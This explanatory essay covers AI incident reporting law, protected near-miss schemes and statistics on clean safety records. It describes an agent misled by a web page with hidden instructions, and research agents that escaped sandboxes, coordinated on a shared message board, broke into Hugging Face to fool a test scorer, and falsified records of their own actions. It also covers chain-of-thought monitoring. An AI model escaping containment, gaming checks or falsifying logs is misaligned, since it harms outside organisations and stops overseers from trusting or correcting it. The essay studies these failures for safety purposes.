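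An agent might read a web page containing hidden instructions and send a user's private data to a stranger. The developer may have failed to filter what the agent reads, which is a system factor. The malicious page is a contextual factor. The agent's cognitive error was to mistake the page's text for its user's wishes. Each cause suggests a different correction, and a reader could not choose among them from a short and plain statement that "the agent disclosed private data."

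Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could distinguish these causes. The first is activity logs, which include the agent's inputs, its actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning that many models write before they act). The second is documents about the system and access to it, which investigators need to test their explanations. The third is information about the agent's tools. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought included a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. Someone who saw only the finished work might have missed the plan.

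Logs also have limits. Researchers found that a model penalised during training for thinking about cheating may still cheat but leave the plan out of its written reasoning. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to the model and its training, but could only hypothesise that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, had combined badly.

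Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish agent traces that show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. This would supply much of the missing evidence, but it would also expose private data, passwords and working attack methods unless someone removed them first. Ezell and colleagues' more limited proposal would include some of the evidence in incident reports and have developers keep the rest for investigators who request it.

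### Who investigates, who orders a fix and who tells competitors

The state laws leave any investigation to the developer. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public, but the state's act gives it no investigators and no power to seize logs. Illinois has much the same arrangement. New York's act includes rulemaking authority, so its office may be able to ask for more. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and California and Illinois can penalise them for not following it. The quality of an investigation therefore depends mainly on what the developer has promised in its framework.

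European law requires more analysis. Article 73 will require a provider to investigate a serious incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The Code requires a root cause analysis for general-purpose models. But Ezell and colleagues, writing about a draft of the Code, noted that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on.

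Neither California's nor Illinois's act lets state officials order a fix. Each state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty if a company fails to report or breaks its own framework, but a company that reports promptly and changes nothing may have complied. The European Commission, by contrast, can require the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. These powers are the nearest thing in AI to an airworthiness directive, although the Commission cannot withdraw a model that the developer never released.

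All these laws are weakest at informing competitors. None of the three acts requires anyone to warn another AI company. California officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and officials in New York and Illinois may also share reports with other parts of government. The yearly summaries go to politicians, and their details are anonymised and combined.

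An incident reported in New York in early January 2027 might not appear in an official summary until a year later. By comparison, United's near miss at Dulles came only about six weeks before the TWA crash on the same approach.

Officials may also struggle to describe an AI incident usefully without identifying the company. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report and still describe the event fully, because thousands of pilots could have been flying that day. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so if an official writes that one company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a company that hosts AI models, people in the industry will know which developer it was. If the official removes enough detail to prevent this, engineers elsewhere may learn only that some agents escaped.

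### What is known about reports so far

Outsiders have little way to check whether companies are reporting incidents. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and its Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first summary until January 2027. The state therefore had no duty to publish even the number of reports in the law's first year.

The California report on frontier AI, which preceded the law, had suggested a more open system, with a public registry of AI incidents like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. The legislature chose secrecy because reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. For example, a report might describe an unrepaired security flaw. This seems a weaker reason for keeping the number of reports secret.

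The first summary will also be hard to interpret. If California received no reports in 2026, that could mean nothing qualified or that companies read the definition narrowly. A large number of reports might mean that AI had become more dangerous or that companies were more candid.

*Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026; lead writer Scott Singer) is the fullest guide to putting the law into practice. It defends California's decision to let companies design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be wrong, but waiting could leave people exposed, so the report treats producing evidence for later policy as the law's main purpose. It does not consider the law sufficient as it stands, since California still has to make sure that companies report enough information about serious incidents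 and decide how officials should sort through it.

The law looks better when judged as a way of gathering evidence than when compared with the whole aviation system. One confidential report could alert California to a kind of failure it had never considered. But the reports will help with novel hazards only if the law's definition of an incident covers them, and lawmakers based that definition on hazards they already had in mind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus around such laws, with bills in Michigan and elsewhere, so other states could copy the definition before California has published anything about how well it works.

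### Voluntary databases

Public databases cover some of what the laws leave out. They include ordinary AI products as well as frontier models, and engineers at any company can read them. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and has a leaderboard to encourage submissions. AIAAIC also takes submissions, and both databases include events that only might have caused harm. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media.

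Voluntary incident databases would have recorded the Hugging Face breach once it became news. They could not have recorded the May escape before July, because OpenAI had not yet made it public. Ezell and colleagues add that these databases usually lack the sensitive evidence that would explain an incident, such as an agent's chain of thought.

Sidhu and colleagues say the databases' different classification schemes matter less than their different definitions, because the schemes answer different questions. Some classify incidents by cause, such as a fault in the training data, and others by harm. But nobody has applied any one scheme to the whole AI Incident Database, so an analyst looking for a pattern has to classify many of the cases first. If the categories are based on today's methods, most new incidents may soon fall under "other".

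Some harms would escape both the databases and the developers' own monitoring. When a harm's effects are thinly spread, it is detected only if the people affected report it, and they may not know that AI was involved. For example, a patient who cannot get an antibiotic is more likely to complain to the pharmacy than to the AI Incident Database.

### Protected reports of near misses

One way to collect reports of near misses is to copy NASA's bargain with pilots. An independent body would receive reports from AI companies and their engineers and pass the lessons to other developers within days. In return, regulators would waive penalties for unintentional violations that hurt nobody.

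The argument for protection is that companies take a risk by being candid. After the July breach, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. Those are reasonable responses to a serious breach, but a lawyer at another company might decide it is safer to write nothing down about an escape that harmed no one. The public would lose little from protection in such a case, because a near miss leaves no victim to compensate.

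The objection is that protection could shield companies from liability when a later failure causes harm. Suppose OpenAI had filed a protected report about the escape in May, and Hugging Face sued after the July breach and wanted to prove that OpenAI knew its test environment leaked. If the protection covered everything in the report, OpenAI would have kept the most damaging evidence out of court by reporting it. Other companies might then report every fault they found for the same reason.

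The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 partly solves this problem in American medicine. Hospitals can send reports of errors to specialist organisations, and courts generally cannot force their disclosure. The Act doesn't protect the patient's original medical record, so an injured patient can still use it. A similar AI law would protect the report but not the logs, emails and test results it was based on. Hugging Face could then demand OpenAI's logs and question its engineers, though it might still struggle to know which logs to ask for. Some companies would still prefer not to report incidents.

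NASA's scheme also protects pilots, whose mistakes are usually unintentional, but does not protect airlines from passengers' lawsuits. An AI near miss may result from a company's decision, such as keeping an evaluation running after an alert. There is a good argument for protecting an engineer who reports that decision, but a much weaker one for excusing the company that made it.

The state laws already protect some engineers. California forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the concerns to directors every quarter. These protections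 help an engineer who is already alarmed. An engineer who has seen something odd but does not know whether it matters gets much less help from them than a pilot gets from NASA.

### An independent investigator

Another proposal is an AI equivalent of the NTSB. METR and Redwood Research did something similar when they published an independent assessment of the July breach, but none of these reporting laws required OpenAI to give them access. A permanent investigator could have the power to demand logs, interview staff and publish its findings without the company's approval. It could also criticise regulators, as the NTSB does.

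Such a body could help with the dispute over liability. American law bars the use of an NTSB report in a lawsuit for damages, though the parties can still use the underlying facts. If the same rule applied to reports on AI incidents, companies might cooperate more readily with investigators, and the public would still learn what happened.

The investigator would need an unaltered copy of the model involved, since the developer may have changed or replaced it within weeks, and would have to guard that copy against theft. It would also need experts, few of whom work outside the companies it would investigate. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Airlines and aircraft makers have supplied investigators with expertise for decades,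 so relying on industry experts need not prevent an AI board from working, but the board would have to recruit from a much smaller industry that pays very well.

An investigator's recommendations would also need someone to enforce them. The FAA can enforce the NTSB's recommendations, but neither California's act nor Illinois's gives any official that power over an AI model.

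## Did AI companies learn from their own near misses in 2026?

A company can learn from its own failures without a reporting law. OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and it has since published much of what its staff noticed and decided.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own "sandbox", an isolated computer with no open access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most its models could do.

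### The warnings

The trouble began in training, before the July tests. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, in a software service they all shared. Others replied in the same way, and the service became an unofficial message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw around then that an agent was using the message board and that agents were online without permission.

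Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run created pages on Hugging Face using credentials that strangers had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the later breach. Hugging Face could still have used the warning, since agents broke in six weeks later with the help of other exposed credentials.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and worked out that agents were using the message board and moving through OpenAI's research network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the shared service the day before, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed the service.

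OpenAI then opened a security incident and took the service offline. Staff rebuilt it, blocked the routes they knew the agents had used, and told the software's maker about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July.

By then two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board. But the leaders handling the July incident did not know it existed or understand why communication between agents mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The rebuild had cleared the board only as a side effect. By the end of 8 July, agents had started a new board and were back on the internet.

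### How OpenAI found out

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July another alert drew attention to agents inside OpenAI that were attacking the company's research systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two while responding to an attack on its own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible for that attack. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

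OpenAI took longer to stop the models. It began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July, blocked the test entirely on 20 July, and by 23 July believed it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed.

### Slow decisions

The delays occurred in different parts of the learning loop. The last row of the table is based on claims in a lawsuit that no court has tested.

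| What the agents did | When OpenAI noticed | When it stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet by 26 May | About the same time | 5 July |
| Moved through the research network in late June | 27 June | 5 July |
| Reached the internet again on 8 July and entered Hugging Face on 11 July | 19 July, with the link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | From 19 July |
| Left a training sandbox and used an outside chatbot on 20 September | Within minutes | About two hours later |

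In May and June, people noticed the problem quickly, but weeks or days passed before anyone stopped it. Acting on those warnings required someone with the authority to stop the work and a reason to think they should. Better detection would have helped in July.

OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. Security teams look for flaws and close them, and there was a flaw on 5 July, so closing it looked like a complete correction. OpenAI kept the assumption that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately, which makes this single-loop learning in Argyris and Schön's terms. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes how the company first saw the breach mainly as a security problem, but later came to see it as the result of models, when faced with hard tasks,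 turning to methods their developers did not want.

It is disputed whether anyone should have foreseen the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, calls it "entirely foreseeable". The claim has some merit, because in May 2026 METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from sandboxes or covering their tracks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta contributed models and information to that work. Escape was therefore a known hazard, but escape by hundreds of supposedly isolated agents working together was much newer. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of agents attacking without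 authorisation.

So the breach mostly involved a listed hazard, though its cause was not on the list. Such a hazard is easier for an organisation to learn from than one nobody has named. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the breach, but did not learn enough in that time to prevent it.

### What OpenAI changed

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security and safety. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September.

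OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before July, automated monitors read the chain of thought in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

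That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI used hindsight during the investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. Their success on this incident is therefore weaker evidence that they would catch the next one. An alert also does little good if the people who receive it let the test continue, as they did on 27 June.

A change in the rules for responders may matter more. In June the test continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. NASA's managers in effect did the opposite before Challenger's last launch, when they treated uncertainty as a reason to carry on.

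OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rule about restarts addresses a mistake OpenAI made on 7 July, when it resumed testing before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

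Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. The scorer did not actually make the check they were trying to get round. Hugging Face's investigators had thought that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of finding one another.

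The corrected explanation suggests a remedy aimed at what agents do when they cannot complete a task honestly. If the agents had wanted the answers, a developer could have hidden them better instead. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. It has since begun training models to report a broken task or stop, instead of trying increasingly risky ways to finish it.

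The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. This makes it harder to learn from AI incidents the way investigators learn from plane crashes, where they can usually assume that the aircraft did not alter its flight recorder.

The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned corrections. It therefore provides a lot of information about the agents but does not test OpenAI's account of why its staff let the June test continue. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators say that, apart from removals they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they chose some of their wording partly to avoid discouraging other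 companies from inviting outsiders.

In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected to these terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. METR itself had asked for more in July. It wanted outside researchers to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data, and warned that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

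OpenAI's own report also left gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that it did not include the instructions given to the agents. Another company would want to see those instructions to judge whether its own tests could go wrong in the same way.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta found similar failures. In the weeks after the breach, both said that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic announced this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations in tests that dated back to April.

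This is an example of companies learning from one another, and it was fast by aviation's standards. Air France had still not copied British Airways' change to the Concorde after five years. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted others to look, or at least to publish.

Less encouragingly, Anthropic's breaches may have happened up to three months before the public heard of them. The affected organisations could not look for damage or close a weakness they did not know about. METR's 44 incidents had been public since May, but the developers, like the airlines that Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied, seem to have needed a more obvious warning.

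### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI had a chance to show what it had learned when another agent escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that an agent left its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and used an outside chatbot. By the state's account, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

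If that is right, OpenAI noticed far faster than in July, when it had taken more than a week. But two hours is four times the 30 minutes that responders are supposed to have for the most severe alerts. Either OpenAI did not rate a sandbox escape as most severe or its staff missed the deadline. In August the company had said it was still working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered an alert.

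OpenAI also reacted much more strongly than it had in June, when it let a test continue after an alert. The Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September the company had said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press connected the pause with incidents from the summer in which agents had probed American government websites, so the escape may not have been the only reason.

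### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK points out that loss of control does not always mean a successful attack. The complaint alleges that agents accessed foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and IBTimes UK lists Australian government websites among the systems involved.

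If the numbers are right, other developers could have studied at most about a third of the incidents. The rest may have been minor, as near misses often are, but outsiders who cannot see them cannot tell whether they share a cause.

The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from raising safety concerns, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (KPBS, 2026). If true, this would be more serious than a gap in monitoring, because better software cannot make up for an engineer who sees something strange and keeps quiet. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and said it would keep sharing information with the Attorney General. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its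 testing before release.

The lawsuit could lead other companies to disclose either more or less. California draws partly on what OpenAI chose to publish, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to publish less. But the state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts and heavily redacted messages, a complaint that a more open company would have avoided.

### Were these cheap lessons?

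Supporters of learning from incidents can make a fair case from these events. Hugging Face survived and reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. After this fairly limited damage, OpenAI changed its monitoring and its rules for stopping work, and other developers disclosed breaches of their own. A list of hazards written in April would probably not have included a message board with 1,200 agents on it.

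The damage was small, but not because of OpenAI's response. The attack ended on 13 July, a week before the company knew about it. The agents were looking for clues about a test, and agents with the same access and a different aim could have done much more harm. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators gives a personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

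The agents were also faster than the people supervising them. After OpenAI spent two days on repairs, the agents took about a day to regain internet access. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, all before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Lessons learned over weeks can improve an organisation's next test, but they come too late to stop an attack that lasts two and a half days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

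If OpenAI had needed a written safety argument before testing agents with reduced safeguards, the earlier warnings might have been harder to dismiss. The argument would surely have included the claim that the agents could not reach the internet. That claim was false by 26 May, so the team that saw agents online would have had grounds to challenge the document and reopen the decision to run the tests. OpenAI took a step towards this in September, when it called for safety documentation before large training runs may continue. However, people can still leave a known hazard open in a safety case and sign it anyway, as they did with the Nimrod.

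For such an argument, someone would also have had to justify each missing safeguard. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. There was a reason to leave some protections out, since restricting a model makes a test of its abilities less informative. But this does not explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, because a monitor can read it without making the agents less capable.

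Developers use these tests to help decide whether a model is safe to release. A rule that developers must show a model is safe before release will require more of these tests, often on models whose abilities nobody yet knows. If the rule applies only to release, it does not cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

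## What can a record without disasters prove?

Hugging Face survived the July attack, and AI agents do a great deal of ordinary work without causing a disaster. Both approaches rely on records like this. A developer that learns from incidents widens access after months without serious trouble, while one that demonstrates safety in advance runs thousands of tests and reports no failures. Statisticians can calculate how strong the evidence from many trials without a disaster is, and it is usually weaker than people expect.

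### The rule of three

Suppose every trial has the same unknown probability p of ending in disaster, and no trial affects another. Each trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n trials all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were large, a long clean record would be very unlikely. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

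Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise call an operation safe because none of their patients had died. They took it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and advised using it for more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can be 95% confident that the death rate is no higher than about 3%.

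The 3% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3%, fewer than one in twenty records of this length would contain no disasters.

### A billion clean sessions

Suppose a company's AI agents have completed a billion sessions without a disaster. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the disaster rate at three per billion sessions. Multiplying this rate by the number of sessions a day gives the number of disasters a day that the record cannot rule out.

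| Sessions a day | Disasters the limit still allows |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.03 a day, or about one a month |
| 100 million | 0.3 a day, or about two a week |
| 1 billion | 3 a day |

At 10 million sessions a day, the company needed 100 days to build up its record, and that record cannot rule out three disasters in the next 100 days. A clean record of any length cannot rule out three disasters over an equal amount of further use. If the product gets ten times as much use, those three could happen within ten days.

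Three mass poisonings per billion sessions would be intolerable, though nobody would worry about losing three files at that rate. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit for a model at a one in ten million chance per year of killing at least 1,000 people. A developer would need 30 million years without such an event to show from its record alone that a model was below that limit.

Some statisticians think the rule can mislead cautious people. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. Suppose the company worries about ten kinds of disaster, none of which has happened in a billion sessions. Adding ten separate limits gives 30 disasters per billion sessions, although the same record supports a limit of three for all ten kinds together. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*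 (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends being "candid" instead of conservative, which means starting from what people already know about the risk.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long a program that has never failed is likely to go on working. For an observer who begins with no idea of the failure rate, they derived a simple answer. In terms of sessions, after n clean ones,

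chance that the next m are also clean = n / (n + m)

After a billion sessions without a disaster, the chance that the next billion will also have none is only one half. An observer can be 95% confident about only the next 53 million sessions, a nineteenth of the record. Aircraft software would have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before an observer could give it an even chance of running for another billion.

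Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy running continuously would fail about once in 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running together, the expected wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and a single failure would be too little evidence for a good estimate of the rate.

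Engineers could instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, which is a small version of learning from incidents. But the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a worse fault. When Butler and Finelli extrapolated the progress of one experimental program, they found that its programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

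Faster testing partly solves the problem. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system acts only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to the same standard in about 16 days. AI developers can also simulate sessions much faster than customers use the product. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that when simulated testing becomes cheap, people have to worry more about whether they can trust the test set-up and the program that marks the results. Passing many tests is weak evidence of safety if a model can pass by cheating, and OpenAI's agents in July were trying to fool such a marking program.

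Neither a test campaign before release nor a clean record afterwards can therefore establish extreme reliability alone. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million without failing must have been almost as confident of that before the test began. Operation supplies more trials than testing, and more realistic ones, but exposes the public to the risk while the evidence comes in.

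Any stronger claim needs a reason why the system cannot fail in a certain way or why a failure cannot do much harm. An ordinary power reactor, for example, cannot explode like a bomb because too small a proportion of its uranium is fissile. Engineers can also design a system so that its safety does not depend on extremely reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that had to be safer than that needed other protection.

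People who disagree about which practices make software safe are disagreeing about how often it will fail, and they need probabilities to settle that. Littlewood and Strigini therefore reject both the view of some engineers that numerical claims about design faults are a waste of effort and the view of others that regulators were right to accept good practice without numbers. How much anyone can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. The 1993 paper did not set a fixed limit, although some readers thought it did.

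### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods combine prior beliefs with later observations. They usually require a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all of those numbers. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed an approach that requires fewer. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else.

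Suppose the assessors are 92% confident that an agent has no fault capable of causing a disaster. If it does have one, they have no idea how often it would strike. The agent then completes n = 1 billion clean sessions, and the company wants to know the chance of a disaster in the next m = 5 billion. If P is the 92% and q is the disaster rate of a faulty agent, the answer is

(1 − P) × [(1 − q)ⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

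The numerator is the chance that the agent is faulty, completes the first billion sessions without a disaster and then causes one. The denominator is the chance that the first billion sessions are free of disasters, whether or not the agent is faulty. The method uses the q that gives the highest result. A very high q would probably have caused a disaster already, and a very low one would make a future disaster unlikely. The worst value here is about one disaster in 2.7 billion sessions, which gives a 4.8% chance of disaster.

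The company can therefore be about 95% confident that the next five billion sessions will pass without a disaster, compared with 53 million for the observer who started from ignorance. Both have the same record, so the difference comes from the 92%.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use this method to decide how fast to expand a fleet of self-driving vehicles. They call the amount of future operation that meets the required confidence the "confidence horizon". With a fixed fleet and 92% initial confidence, one clean year supports another five. If the fleet starts at zero and adds the same number of vehicles each year, the total distance driven rises with the square of time. Six times the distance then takes only √6, or about 2.45, times as long, so one clean year supports only another 1.45 years. An AI company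 could use the same calculation to decide how many customers to admit each month.

Strong initial confidence can also reduce the testing needed. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars kill no more people per mile than average American drivers. The conservative method requires 69 million if the assessors are already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than those drivers.

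The weak point is the source of such confidence, which Bishop and colleagues treat as a separate problem. They do not expect anyone to be confident that a car for ordinary public roads has no dangerous faults. The established methods for checking conventional software are also less effective for machine learning. A general-purpose AI model meets a wider range of situations than a car, so a figure like 92% would be very hard to defend for a frontier model.

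A carefully argued claim can also be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, limit the chance of an accident on the next occasion by

P × q₁ + (1 − P) × q₂

where P is now the probability that the safety claim is correct, q₁ is the claimed accident rate, and q₂ is the worst believable rate if the claim is wrong. Take a claim of one in a billion that is 99% likely to be right, with a worst case of one in a thousand. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in 100,000. The risk that a cautious person should assume is 10,000 times the claimed figure, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt. Changing the claim to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

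A developer in this position should work on the second term. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) suggests backup claims, which give a weaker limit that still holds if the main claim fails. For the hospital purchasing agent, the main claim might be that it orders sensibly, and the backup claim might be that ordinary software rejects any order above two weeks' supply. If a backup lowered the worst case in the last example from one in a thousand to one in 100,000, the total risk would fall to about one in ten million.

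Operating without accidents also lowers the accident rate that someone can justify claiming, but slowly. Someone who is 80% confident in a rate of one in 100,000 missions needs about 1,000 accident-free missions to justify claiming even one in 10,000.

### New models, identical copies and new uses

These calculations assume that the system stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing supports a claim about reliability only for the version of the software tested. AI companies change their models often, and the assistant in the example by Clymer and colleagues changes every 24 hours. If each change could matter, the only relevant record is one day long. By the rule of three, that record can't exclude a rate of three disasters a day, however many people use the assistant.

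*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes methods that give some credit for operation before a change if assessors have reason to think the change was an improvement. For AI, that reason can be hard to find. The changes that made GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025 had each looked beneficial. A more capable model may also be able to cause harm that its predecessor could not, and the predecessor's clean record is no evidence about that harm.

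Copies of one model also tend to fail together. Suppose the forty hospitals had used their purchasing agents for 1,000 days without causing a shortage. That makes 40,000 hospital-days, but only 1,000 separate trials if every copy responds to the news in the same way. The rule still allows three failures in the next 1,000 days, but each could involve all forty hospitals instead of one.

The record is even weaker if the failure needs a trigger. If the news reported only five drug shortages in those 1,000 days, the agents faced only five relevant trials. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of p ≈ 0.45. After nearly three years without a disaster, the hospitals could not rule out a 45% chance that the next report would cause one.

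Researchers can allow for correlation between test results. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, derives its test cases from 76 original tasks. Cases from the same task are likely to turn out alike, so it calculates its margins of error by resampling whole tasks instead of single cases. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative Bayesian approach to tests that may not be independent.

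Shared failures also weaken safeguards that use one program to check another. Suppose three programs decide by majority vote, and each is wrong one time in a million. If they fail independently, at least two will be wrong about three times in a trillion. If they all fail on the same inputs, the vote will be wrong one time in a million, as often as a single program.

In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as Butler and Finelli recount. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so one program's failure on an input makes another's more likely.

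Testing can easily miss joint failures between programs. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 10,000 hours and programs fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed the programs fail independently would underestimate the rate of system failure by a factor of more than 300.

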